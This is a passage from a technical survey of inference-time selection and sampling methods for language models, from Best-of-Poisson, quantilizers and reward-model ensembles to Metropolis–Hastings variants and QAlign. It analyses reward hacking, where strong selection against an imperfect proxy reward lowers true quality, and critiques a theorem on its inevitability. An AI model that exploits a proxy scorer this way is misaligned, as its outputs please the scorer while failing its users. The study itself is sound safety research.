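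Best-of-Poisson's distribution is almost exactly a tilt by rank, which has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues find that its divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above the smallest possible for its win rate. This result assumes that rewards are uniform, so it does not imply that the distribution is close to a tilt by the original reward. The practical gain is small because best-of-N is already close to the optimum. To match the 66.7% win rate of best-of-2, Best-of-Poisson uses 2.36 draws on average and has a KL divergence of 0.173 nats instead of 0.193. A more useful property is that μ can take any positive value, so a user can select more weakly than best-of-2 does.

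HedgeTune, from the same paper, sets N, μ or λ from a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, then looks for the setting at which slightly stronger selection would leave the mean true reward unchanged. For best-of-N, this means solving

∫₀¹ t(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0

where t(u) is the mean true reward at rank u. For A to E the solution is 11.8, which rounds to the correct N of 12. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that a candidate's rank and its true reward have zero covariance within a set of candidates, on average, when we weight each candidate by its probability of selection.

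Solving for a single point makes sense only if the curve of true reward has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem, under the heading "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", that for certain families of distributions, the mean of any bounded true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. In these families, stronger selection always shifts probability towards higher ranks, and the relative rate of change increases with rank. Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson both meet these conditions.

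As stated, the theorem is false. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.99 to 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. The mean true reward under best-of-N then falls from 0.63 at N = 3 to 0.27 at N = 30, rises to 0.70 at N = 250 and falls to 0.37 at N = 1,000. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of selection. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as rank increases, as in the similar result from Gui, Shao and colleagues.

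Even then, a rise followed by a fall is only one of four possible shapes, the same four that Yano and colleagues describe for accuracy. A fall at large N requires the true reward to decline near the top of the ranking, so it is inevitable only for scorers with that flaw. Plotting the whole curve before trusting HedgeTune's solution is useful because the solution could be a trough or the lower of two peaks.

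Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using an artificial true reward that fell as the proxy reward rose among the highest-scoring responses. When this reversal covered the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ gained about 10% more true reward than untuned best-of-N at the same N, for N of about 50 or more. In a second test, they used small trained reward models to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model to supply the true rewards. Where the true reward rose and then fell, all three methods avoided the fall with suitable settings. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, not selecting at all worked best.

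### A random member of the top fraction

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proposes a simpler way to stop N from strengthening the selection. The user fixes a number M and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and sort them by score, breaking ties at random.
2. Return a random member of the top k, where k is N/M rounded up.

With N = 100 and M = 10, the method picks at random from the ten highest-scoring samples. If N is no larger than M, it picks the highest-scoring sample, as in ordinary best-of-N.

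A draw of rank u is in the top k if fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws rank above it, and the method then returns it with probability 1/k. Any of the N draws could be the one returned, so the density ratio is

(N/k) × P(fewer than k of the other N − 1 draws rank above u)

The probability can't exceed 1 and N/k can't exceed M, so no response becomes more than M times as likely as before, however large N is. As N grows, the ratio approaches M for the top 1/M of the proposal and 0 for everything else. The next table shows the resulting mean true quality of the selected response for A to E.

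| Method | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 3.24 | 1.46 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Random member of the top tenth | 3.24 | 3.48 | 3.56 | 3.60 |

In the limit, the method returns D 90% of the time and E 10% of the time. The user still has to choose M well, because with M = 100 the top fraction would contain only E.

Sriraman and Block prove that win-rate regret is at most about M·e, plus the share of the comparator out of reach at M, plus 1/N, where e is the pairwise error. The first two terms match those for best-of-N with M in place of N, but here increasing N with M fixed can't make the bound worse. They also claim that the total variation distance from the limiting distribution is at most 1/N. The loss in win rate does satisfy that bound, but the distance shrinks more slowly. For example, with N = 100 and M = 10, about 12% of the returned responses come from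 outside the proposal's top tenth.

The extra draws raise the proxy win rate only modestly. With M = 16, it is 94.1% at N = 16 and 96.6% at N = 160, and it approaches 96.9% as N grows further. The support for the method consists of proofs. Sriraman and Block themselves expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where users don't need performance to stay high as N grows.

The limiting distribution is a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to choosing the highest-scoring action. Taylor's guarantee concerns any cost that is never negative, including one that the designer hasn't thought of. Since no output becomes more than M times as likely,

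expected cost after selection ≤ M × expected cost under the proposal

Suppose E causes damage of 1,000 and the other responses cause none. The expected damage is 10 for a single draw, 100 for a random member of the proposal's top tenth, which is exactly the limit, and 634 for best-of-100. If we don't know which responses cause damage, we can guarantee this limit only by capping the density ratio at M. Returning a random member of the top 1/M gives the highest mean score that such a cap allows.

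How much the guarantee helps depends on how safe the proposal is. If a single draw from the proposal causes a disaster once in a thousand tries, a quantilizer with M = 100 could cause one in every ten. Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of M, so the quantilizer's advantage is that its user can search more widely without weakening the guarantee.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues proposed InferenceTimePessimism as the method that reaches their lower limit on regret. It penalises the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, because the chi-squared divergence limits how far selection can multiply the reward error. For a penalty of strength β, the best distribution has the density ratio

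max(0, (r − t)/β)

where t is the threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio is zero up to the threshold and then rises in a straight line with the score, whereas the ratio for a tilted distribution rises exponentially. The method approximates this distribution in three steps:

1. Draw and score N responses, and find the t for which max(0, (r − t)/β) averages 1 over them.
2. Go through a second set of N responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its density ratio. A response with the maximum possible reward has an acceptance probability of 1.
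3. Return the first accepted response, or one further draw if none is accepted.

For A to E with β = 0.11, t is 3. The method accepts E whenever it appears, accepts D half the time and rejects A, B and C. It therefore returns D 82% of the time and E 18% of the time. The mean quality is 3.27, the highest for any β in this example. The second step takes about 18 draws on average.

Ignoring constants, the regret is at most

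√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the root of the mean squared reward error. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the lower limit. This takes roughly R·√C/ε draws for rewards between 0 and R. With R = C = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 draws for a regret of 0.001, while best-of-N at its best N uses about 100 draws for a regret of 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can reach the limit with substantially fewer than 1/ε draws. Once β is fixed, more draws can't raise the bound. True quality can still slip if it started out better than the bound required.

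In their experiments, Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and used the same samples for both steps. The table shows the percentage change in the accuracy of the model Phi-3-Mini relative to a single draw. Each cell gives the figure for InferenceTimePessimism first, then the figure for best-of-8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU, mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
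| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve cases, but the difference clearly exceeded the reported uncertainty only for OASST on GSM8K. The comparison also favoured InferenceTimePessimism, because it used the best β while best-of-N used a very large, untuned N. Sriraman and Block interpret the same paper's results as showing that best-of-N with a tuned N mostly did better, either by being more accurate or by using fewer samples. Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because all these tasks have answers that are right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal in that setting.

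The choice of objective matters here too. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which InferenceTimePessimism, even with the best β, has arbitrarily many times the win-rate regret of the top-fraction method.

### Best-of-Tails

Hsu and colleagues turn their advice about crowded and rare high scores into a method called Best-of-Tails. For each prompt, it chooses weights between the linear ones of the pessimistic approach, which suit crowded scores, and the exponential ones of soft best-of-N, which suit rare high scores:

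1. Draw N candidates and rescale their scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the K highest scores, with K about √N. For each one, divide the next-highest score's distance from 1 by this score's distance from 1. The average logarithm of these ratios is κ, the Hill estimate of the tail.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median of κ over many prompts.
4. Pick a candidate with probability proportional to (1 + (α − 1)·r/λ)^(1/(α−1)).

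In step 2, "next-highest" means the highest score outside the top K. As α approaches 1, the weights become those of soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 they are linear.

Adapting α can make the selection very weak. Suppose N = 16 and the top five scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top four are 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 below 1, and the fifth is 0.4 below, so κ is 1.39. If κ₀ is 0.5, α is 1.73. With λ = 0.1, soft best-of-N would give the top candidate 33 times the weight of the fifth, but Best-of-Tails gives it only 1.7 times the weight, close to the 1.5 times that linear weights would give.

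Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH. They generated 4,096 responses per prompt, drew samples of 1 to 1,024 from them and averaged over ten trials. They also used 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, with 12,600 responses each. Best-of-Tails did best in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH. In others it only matched an existing method, behaving like best-of-N for Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on MMLU and like the pessimistic method for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-RM on GSM8K.

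The pessimistic baseline may be weaker than the method of Huang and colleagues. As Hsu and colleagues write it, the weights are proportional to the reward, with no threshold below which a response gets zero weight. If the mean score is 0.9, these weights make a response with a perfect score at most 1.11 times as likely as before, which may explain why the baseline stopped improving early.

The estimate of κ is also noisy below about 50 samples, a mixture of several groups of scores can distort it, and a score of exactly 1 makes it infinite. More fundamentally, κ depends only on proxy scores, so the method would weaken the selection equally whether E is excellent or useless.

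### Improving the oracle with an ensemble

The other approach is to keep the selection strong and correct the scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four members score E at 5, the fifth scores it at 1, and all five score D at 4. E's mean is 4.2, so the mean still selects E. E's lowest score is 1, so the second rule selects D. E's variance is 2.56, and subtracting half of it from the mean leaves 2.92, so the third rule selects D too.

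The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to write the responses and a 7-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards. With proxies of 44 million parameters and N up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% over the average single proxy. With a quarter of the training comparisons deliberately mislabelled, the improvement was about 75%. True reward did not fall at large N when the ensemble used the lowest-score or variance rule, but it did fall when the ensemble used the mean score and the labels were noisy. Ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, so the benefit isn't limited to very small reward models.

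An ensemble of five reward models needs five scores per candidate but no extra generation. The added scoring takes little time compared with generating a long response, but a lot if each score requires running a slow test. The ensemble also needs four more training runs than a single reward model, though each can start from the same pretrained model.

That shared starting point is also the ensemble's main weakness. If all five members score E at 5, the mean and the lowest score are both 5 and the variance is zero, so every rule selects E. Coste and colleagues note that the lowest score protects against overoptimisation only if at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. Their members shared a pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the final layer's starting weights and the order of the data. If the training comparisons favour long answers, all five will probably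 learn to favour them.

Suppose quality and ordinary scoring noise each have a variance of 1, and half of the noise variance is common to all scorers in the ensemble. Best-of-100 with one scorer then raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations. Averaging five scorers increases the gain to 1.98, but averaging more can't increase it above 2.05. If the scorers' errors were independent, averaging five would give 2.29. Adding a different kind of scorer, such as a test suite alongside a reward model, may therefore help more than adding several scorers of the same kind.

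### What each method needs

None of the selection methods needs the likelihoods of outputs, so they all work with a model that returns only text. Some use the size of the scores, while others use only their order. In the table, R is the range of the scores.

| Method | Settings | Use of scores | Density ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | Order | N |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | Order | μ + 1 |
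| Random member of the top fraction | N, M | Order | M |
| Soft best-of-N | N, λ | Size | exp(R/λ), and never above N |
| InferenceTimePessimism | N, β | Size | About 1 + R/β |
| Best-of-Tails | N, λ, K, κ₀ | Size | exp(1/λ) for α near 1, 1 + 1/λ for α = 2 |

None of these methods needs true rewards to run, but true rewards are the only reliable way to choose the settings. A user who has them can also tune N for plain best-of-N, so the methods should be compared with best-of-N at its tuned N. For A to E, the next table gives the mean true quality when the settings are tuned for the case where E is worthless, and the result of the same settings if E is worth 5. The table includes best-of-100 for comparison, and its last three rows assume many candidates.

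| Method | E is worth 0 | E is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12 | 3.25 | 3.82 |
| Best-of-100 | 1.46 | 4.63 |
| Best-of-Poisson, 12.5 draws on average | 3.22 | 3.81 |
| Soft best-of-N, λ = 0.85 | 2.74 | 3.46 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.11 | 3.27 | 4.18 |
| Random member of the top tenth | 3.60 | 4.10 |

The top-fraction method does so well partly because the top tenth happens to consist of D and E. A different error would change how the methods rank. If the scorer gave E 50 instead of 5, soft best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism would return E almost every time at these settings, while the methods that use only the order of the scores would give the same results.

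Plain best-of-N with a tuned N should do about as well as the alternatives when answers are simply right or wrong, or when the goal is a high win rate and the scorer has a low pairwise error. With an exact oracle, weakening the selection only lowers quality. The alternatives are more useful when the size of the true reward matters, or when N is likely to grow after tuning, for example because generation becomes cheaper. In that last case, a fixed M is the easiest safeguard to check, since it limits how much any response's probability can increase, regardless of the scorer.

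## Correcting selection when a fixed target must be sampled

The methods so far are all designed to return a good output. Some tasks instead need each output to appear with a particular probability, and best-of-N is unsuitable for these tasks even if its scores are exact.

### Tasks with a fixed target

Bayesian inference is the best-known case. It multiplies a *prior*, a distribution over the unknown quantities, by the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data for each possible set of values. The product, rescaled to sum to 1, is the *posterior*. In *Eryn*, Karnesis, Katz and colleagues (2023) present a program for sampling posteriors, built mainly for LISA, a planned space-based gravitational-wave observatory. They expect LISA to pick up about ten million sources at once and to resolve only about ten thousand of them individually, so astronomers need to know how uncertain each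 estimate is. Drawing N sets of values from the prior and keeping the one with the highest likelihood would give a single good fit. With a large N, repeating this would give almost the same fit each time, so the estimates would look far more certain than they are.

Simulations have the same problem. Suppose a company uses a language model to imitate customers, and 5% of the replies are complaints. If the scorer ranks complaints below all other replies, best-of-16 will practically never return one. Selection also distorts estimates about a model, such as the share of its answers that contain an error.

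Best-of-N can fail to sample from two kinds of target. In the customer example, the target is the proposal itself, and any selection by score distorts it. In Bayesian inference, the target is a distribution specified in advance, and the reward may be the logarithm of its density. A candidate's *importance weight* is the target's density at that candidate divided by the proposal's. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant usually makes no difference.

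| Target | Importance weight of a candidate |
|---|---|
| The proposal | 1 |
| A declared distribution with density π | π divided by the proposal's density |
| The posterior, with the prior as proposal | Likelihood |
| The tilted distribution | exp(reward/β) |

When the reward is the logarithm of the target density, exp(reward) is the correct weight only if the proposal is uniform. With any other proposal, using this weight would oversample the outputs that the proposal favours.

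### A two-state example

Suppose there are only two outputs, state 1 and state 2. The proposal gives each a probability of 1/2, while the target gives them 1/3 and 2/3. We draw K candidates and compare two ways of choosing one. (Work on these samplers often writes K instead of N.)

| Probability of returning state 2 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the likelier candidate | 0.750 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
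| Pick in proportion to weight | 0.583 | 0.627 | 0.657 | 0.665 |
| Target | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Keeping the most likely of K candidates is best-of-N with the log density as the reward. It returns state 1, the less likely state, only if all K draws are state 1, so the result tends to the target's mode as K grows. It uses only the order of the two probabilities, so it would give the same results for target probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 as for 0.01 and 0.99.

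Picking a candidate with probability proportional to its weight is called *importance resampling*. With K = 2, both candidates are state 2 a quarter of the time. Half the time there is one of each, and the method then picks state 2 with probability 2/3. The overall probability of picking state 2 is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, or about 0.583. This probability approaches 2/3 as K grows, with a remaining error of about 0.15/K. For a tilted target, this procedure is soft best-of-N.

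Repeating the procedure doesn't remove the error, because each round has the same bias. A million rounds with K = 2 would still return state 2 about 58% of the time.

### Why reweighting the winners fails

Someone who has stored only the winners of best-of-N might try to recover the proposal by weighting them. Selection makes an output of rank u N·u^(N−1) times as likely, so a weight of 1/(N·u^(N−1)) should cancel it. These weights are correct on average. For continuous rewards, however, their mean square is

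∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · [1/(N·u^(N−1))]² du = ∫₀¹ 1/(N·u^(N−1)) du

which is infinite for any N of at least 2, because the last expression grows too fast near u = 0. The weights therefore have infinite variance.

With discrete outputs the variance is finite but can still be enormous. For responses A to E at N = 16, the weights are:

| Response | Probability in one draw | Probability under best-of-16 | Weight needed |
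|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.0000004 | 931,000 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0033 | 90 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.182 | 1.1 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.666 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.149 | 0.07 |

A thousand winners will almost certainly not include A, the model's most common response. Even if the other four responses appear exactly as often as expected, the reweighted mean reward is 2.68 instead of the true 2.01. The error can't be detected from the sample, because the largest weight in it is only 90.

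Keeping all the candidates solves this. A thousand runs of best-of-16 generate 16,000 responses, of which about 6,400 are A. All 16,000 are independent draws from the proposal, so their unweighted average estimates the mean reward to within about 0.01, and no extra responses are needed.

We can reuse the same pool for another target by weighting every candidate and dividing by the total weight once, at the end. In the two-state example, weighting all 2,000 candidates from a thousand pairs together estimates the probability of state 2 with a bias of less than 0.0001, compared with 0.083 when we pick one candidate from each pair. The estimate still has random error, and it is reliable only if the pool includes the outputs that matter most to the target.

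### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces independent samples from the exact target. The user draws a candidate and accepts it with probability w/M, where w is its weight and M is at least as large as any possible weight. If the candidate is rejected, the user draws again.

In the two-state example, the weights are 2/3 and 4/3, so M can be 4/3. The method always accepts state 2 and accepts state 1 half the time. Accepted samples are therefore twice as likely to be state 2 as state 1, as the target requires. The method takes 4/3 draws on average, while importance resampling uses two draws and still samples from the wrong distribution.

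If the weights average 1 under the proposal, the average number of draws is M. For a tilted target, the user needs to know only the highest possible reward, and accepts each candidate with probability exp((reward − highest reward)/β). For A to E with β = 1, this takes 10.8 draws on average. With β = 0.55, which gives the tilted distribution about the same KL divergence as best-of-16, it takes about 32. The average rises quickly as β falls. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, it could be as high as e^20, or about 485 million draws.

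The method is exact only if M is an upper bound on the reward. Suppose the user has never seen E, which makes up one draw in a hundred, and takes 4 as the highest reward. With β = 1, the method then accepts D and E every time, and returns E in 4.3% of cases instead of the correct 10.8%. Limiting the number of draws also biases the result if the user returns an ordinary draw when none has been accepted. With a limit of 32 draws, no draw is accepted in about 4.5% of runs in the β = 1 example.

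### The Metropolis–Hastings correction

If M is unknown or too large, a *Markov chain* can replace independent samples. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each output depends only on the one before it. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm proposes an output y when the chain is at x, and accepts the move with probability

min(1, [π(y)·q(x|y)] / [π(x)·q(y|x)])

where π is the target and q(y|x) is the probability of proposing y from x. If the algorithm rejects the move, the chain stays at x and counts it again. The formula uses only ratios of target probabilities, so the target doesn't have to sum to 1.

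The rule works because it makes the probability flow from x to y equal to the flow from y to x, a property called *detailed balance*. A chain that has the target distribution at one step therefore still has it at the next. Andrieu, Lee and Livingstone (2021), in *A general perspective on the Metropolis–Hastings kernel*, explain that most designs rely on detailed balance because checking directly that a chain preserves its target usually involves an intractable integral.

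We can now repair the K = 2 winner in the two-state example by treating it as a proposal. The winner is state 2 with probability 3/4 and state 1 with probability 1/4. For a move from state 1 to state 2, the ratio is (2/3 × 1/4)/(1/3 × 3/4) = 2/3, so we accept two moves in three. For a move back, the ratio is 3/2, so we always accept. The flows are:

- From state 1 to state 2: 1/3 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/6
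- From state 2 to state 1: 2/3 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/6

The flows balance, so the chain's long-run distribution is exactly the target. If the chain starts in state 1, its probability of being in state 2 is 0.500 after one round, 0.625 after two, 0.656 after three and 0.664 after four. Each round divides the remaining error by four.

The corrected chain samples the right target, but selection doesn't make it converge faster. A chain that proposes a single unselected draw always accepts a proposed move to state 2 and accepts half of the proposed moves back to state 1. It therefore leaves state 1 with probability 1/2 and state 2 with probability 1/4, the same as the corrected chain, but uses half as many draws. Stronger selection slows convergence, because with the best of four draws as the proposal, the algorithm accepts only 2 in 15 proposed moves to state 2, and each round removes 19% of the error.

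This slowdown can be extreme. Suppose we use the best-of-16 winner as a proposal for the tilted distribution of A to E with β = 1. The target gives A a probability of 7.9%, but the proposal almost never returns it. To match that probability, the chain must stay at A for about 200,000 rounds on average each time it gets there. The correction also requires the winner's probability, which depends on its rank, and the user would normally have to estimate that rank.

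### Multiple-try Metropolis

*Multiple-try Metropolis* chooses among several candidates without needing the winner's overall probability. Liu, Liang and Wong gave the method its general form in 2000, building on an idea from molecular simulation. Yang and Liu (2021), in *Convergence Rate of Multiple-Try Metropolis Independent Sampler*, set out one round, starting from the current point x:

1. Draw K tries from the proposal at x. Give each try y the weight w(y|x), which can be π(y)/q(y|x).
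2. Pick one try, y, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Draw K − 1 *balancing tries* from the proposal at y, and add x to them as the Kth.
4. Move to y with probability min(1, S/S′). S is the total weight of the tries from step 1, and S′ is the total weight of the set from step 3, with weights w(·|y). Otherwise stay at x.

In the two-state example, we can use weights of 1 and 2. Suppose K = 2, the chain is at state 2 and both tries are state 1, so S is 2. If the balancing try is state 2, S′ is 2 + 2 = 4, and the chain moves with probability 1/2. Averaged over all possible draws, the chain leaves state 1 with probability 7/12 and state 2 with probability 7/24, so under the target distribution the flow in each direction is 7/36.

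The balancing tries are needed because the chance of picking y in step 2 depends on the other tries. In a move from y back to x, the other tries would be drawn from the proposal at y, and the balancing tries supply them. Without the balancing tries, the acceptance rule has no matching probability for the reverse move, and detailed balance fails. The next table shows the effect of omitting parts of the procedure when K = 2.

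| Version | Long-run probability of state 2 |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.667 |
| Always move to the picked try | 0.583 |
| Accept using only π(y)/π(x) | 0.737 |
| Draw K balancing tries and leave out x | 0.628 |

Zhou explains in *Multiple-try MCMC without Rejection* that including the current point x in the set of new draws ensures that each possible move has a possible reverse. Omitting x is an easy mistake because it looks unnecessary there.

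Zhou also shows how to reuse the balancing tries when the proposal is symmetric and the weight function is suitable. The chain always moves to y, and the balancing set becomes the list of tries for the next round. Weighting each visited point by 1/S corrects for the missing rejections. Because the resulting sample is weighted, the method is better suited to estimating an average than to producing one output to show a user.

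*On the flexibility of the design of Multiple Try Metropolis schemes* (Martino and Read, 2012) describes a valid way to avoid drawing balancing tries. The program reuses the unpicked tries and multiplies the acceptance ratio by the probability of drawing them from y divided by the probability of drawing them from x. The tries came from around x, so this factor is usually small. If the proposal takes normal steps and y is one standard deviation from x, each unpicked try typically multiplies the ratio by about 0.61, and nine together multiply it by about 0.01. In the paper's simulations, the acceptance rate rose at first as tries were added, then fell, and performance generally got worse.

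The choice among the tries doesn't have to follow their weights. Doig and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Multiple-Try Metropolis Algorithms*, derive the acceptance probability for any selection rule:

min(1, [π(y)·q(x|y)·P(pick x from the balancing set)] / [π(x)·q(y|x)·P(pick y from the tries)])

The formula also allows the hard choice of best-of-N. The chain can then move only if x would have won in the balancing set. With K = 2 and random tie-breaking, the two-state chain leaves state 1 with probability 3/8 and state 2 with probability 3/16. The chain is still exact, but it moves less often than with weighted choice.

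### Independent proposals

The usual proposals for multiple-try Metropolis are small random steps from the current point. A language model that answers the same prompt again ignores its previous answer, so its proposals are independent of the current point. In that case there is no need for new balancing tries. Yang and Liu take the original K tries and replace y with x, which gives an acceptance probability of

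min(1, W/(W − w(y) + w(x)))

where W is the total weight of the tries. As Karnesis and colleagues point out, this saves K − 1 evaluations of the target in every round. For the two-state example with K = 2, the chain leaves each state with the same probabilities as before.

*On the fundamental limitations of multiproposal Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (Pozza and Zanella, 2024) describes a method, proposed by Tjelmeland in 2004, that leads to an even simpler rule when the proposals are independent. The user adds the current output to the K new candidates and picks one of the K + 1 in proportion to weight. This needs no separate acceptance step, because picking the current output rejects all the new candidates. With K = 2, the two-state chain leaves state 1 with probability 0.45 and state 2 with probability 0.225, so the flow in each direction is 0.15.

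Soft best-of-N needs only a small change to sample the exact tilted distribution in the long run, even with a small N. The user runs it repeatedly on the same prompt and adds each round's winner to the next round's candidates. Successive outputs are often identical, and the early ones still depend on the starting sample. The change is therefore useful for collecting many samples for one prompt, but of little help to someone who needs a single answer.

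### How much the extra tries can help

More tries reduce the error further in each round but require more computation. Yang and Liu worked out the exact rate at which the independent version approaches its target, and proved that one round with K tries is less efficient than K rounds of ordinary Metropolis–Hastings. In the two-state example, one round with K = 2 divides the remaining error by 8, while two ordinary rounds divide it by 16. With K = 4, the factors are about 17 and 256.

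Pozza and Zanella proved that if a method draws K candidates and then either moves to one or stays put, no selection rule can make its chain converge more than K times as fast as a comparable chain with one candidate per round. A round with K candidates usually takes at least K times as much computation, and ordinary multiple-try Metropolis evaluates the target at up to 2K − 1 new points. K = 1 is therefore the best choice on a computer that evaluates candidates one after another.

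A computer that evaluates all the candidates at once could still save time, but often not much. Pozza and Zanella studied targets with a single peak whose log density is smooth and strongly concave, using candidates generated by adding normally distributed steps to the current point. They found that in high dimensions, even with the best step size, K candidates give a speed-up of at most order (log K)². Raising K from 100 to 10,000 only quadruples (log K)².

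That theorem doesn't apply to text, and Pozza and Zanella cite work on choosing variables for a statistical model in which the gain does grow in proportion to K. Parallel tries can also shorten the initial period before a chain is close to its target. Running K separate chains produces K times as many samples but doesn't shorten that period. Karnesis and colleagues use multiple tries for their gravitational-wave analysis because they can evaluate many likelihoods in parallel.

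The proposal usually deserves more attention than the weights. In simulations by Doig and Wang, the form of the proposal had the largest effect on performance, and the choice of weight function had little effect.

In *Mad Props* (May 2026), Glatt-Holtz, Holbrook and colleagues studied what happens as the number of candidates grows without limit. Picking among random steps in proportion to target density, which they call the "bubble bath", is biased in general. The number of operations in a direct correction grows with the square of the number of candidates, and the multiple-try correction nearly doubles the computation.

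Another proposed rule, the "slingshot", divides each candidate's target density by its probability under the proposal. This favours candidates far from the current point, because the proposal rarely produces them. As the number of candidates tends to infinity, each round gives an independent sample from the target. With a finite number, the samples are biased if the proposal depends on the current point, though a multiple-try step can remove this bias.

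Another solution is to change the proposals by first drawing a random centre near the current point, then drawing all the candidates around that centre. This makes the current point and the candidates interchangeable, so picking among them in proportion to target density is exact. Glatt-Holtz and colleagues had earlier run a similar method on a graphics processor, with 100,000 candidates per round, for a target with many separate peaks. They consider the choice between this approach and multiple-try Metropolis an open question.

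### Rewriting part of a response

*QAlign*, the method introduced in *Sample, Don't Search*, uses Metropolis–Hastings to sample the tilted distribution of a language model. Each step changes the end of the current response:

1. Choose a position in the response at random.
2. Have the model rewrite everything from that position onwards.
3. Accept the new response with probability min(1, exp((new reward − old reward)/β) × old length/new length). Otherwise keep the old one.

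The model's own probabilities cancel because the same model defines the target and generates the new ending. The length ratio remains because a longer response has more positions to choose from. Suppose β is 1 and a rewrite raises the reward by 0.5. The method always accepts the rewrite if the length is unchanged, but only 82% of the time if the length doubles. The user needs only a model that can continue a given text, not its token probabilities.

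Each step rewrites half the response on average and requires one call to the reward model. The steps must run in sequence, so a chain of 100 steps takes much longer than 100 parallel draws, though it generates fewer tokens. Separate chains can run in parallel.

The chain eventually converges to the correct distribution, but after a finite number of steps it still depends on its starting response. It can also be slow to revise an early mistake, because successive responses usually share their opening. For a 500-token response, only one step in 500 proposes rewriting the whole text, so a mathematical solution that begins with the wrong method may remain for many steps.

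In the paper's experiments, the final output is the most common answer among the chain's responses or, for open-ended tasks, the response most similar to the others, rather than a random sample from the chain. On GSM8K, with a reward model trained for the task, this raised accuracy by 35% relative to a single response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a general reward model and a different language model, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 57%. Unlike with best-of-N, accuracy didn't fall as computation increased.

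Voting probably explains part of QAlign's advantage over best-of-N, so a fairer comparison is with weighted majority voting, which draws independent responses, gives each the weight exp(reward/β) and returns the answer with the largest total weight. Suppose three responses give the answer 12 with a reward of 1 each, and one gives 15 with a reward of 2. With β = 1, the totals are 8.2 for 12 and 7.4 for 15, so the vote returns 12, while best-of-4 returns 15. Both QAlign and weighted voting approach the best decision under the same tilted distribution as computation grows. QAlign did better in the experiments, which suggests that exploring near good responses has some benefit over starting again each time.

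Neither method corrects errors in the reward, so the user still has to choose a good target.

### Drafting with a smaller model

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, reduce the cost of each candidate instead. A small "draft" model writes several versions of the next reasoning step, and a larger "base" model computes how likely it would have been to write each one. Computing these probabilities takes a single pass through the base model, which is much faster than generating the text. The method then picks a version with probability proportional to

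exp(reward/β) × base probability/draft probability

The second factor corrects for sampling from the draft model instead of the base model. If the draft model writes a step 50% of the time and the base model writes it 20% of the time, the factor is 0.4. Without this factor, the method would approach the draft model's tilted distribution. Both models must supply probabilities, so the method doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

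The remaining bias is the same kind as in the two-state example, and it disappears only as the number of candidates grows. Geuter and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the target from the output distribution is at most ε if the number of candidates is at least

[(χ² + 1)·exp(2R/β) − 1] / (exp(ε) − 1)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the base model from the draft and rewards lie between 0 and R. The experiments use rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05. Even if the two models were identical, a guarantee of 0.1 nats would then require about 2 × 10^18 candidates. The bound assumes the worst case, so the actual bias may be far smaller, but the theorem gives no useful assurance at practical sizes.

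The full method also has a fallback. If the picked step's reward, adjusted for the two models' probabilities, is below a threshold, the base model writes a fresh set of candidates and soft best-of-N picks from those. The fallback improved accuracy in the experiments, but the bound above applies to the method without it. The bound also covers only one step at a time. Tilting each step separately doesn't generally give the tilted distribution for whole responses, because each step's weights don't account for how good the possible continuations are.

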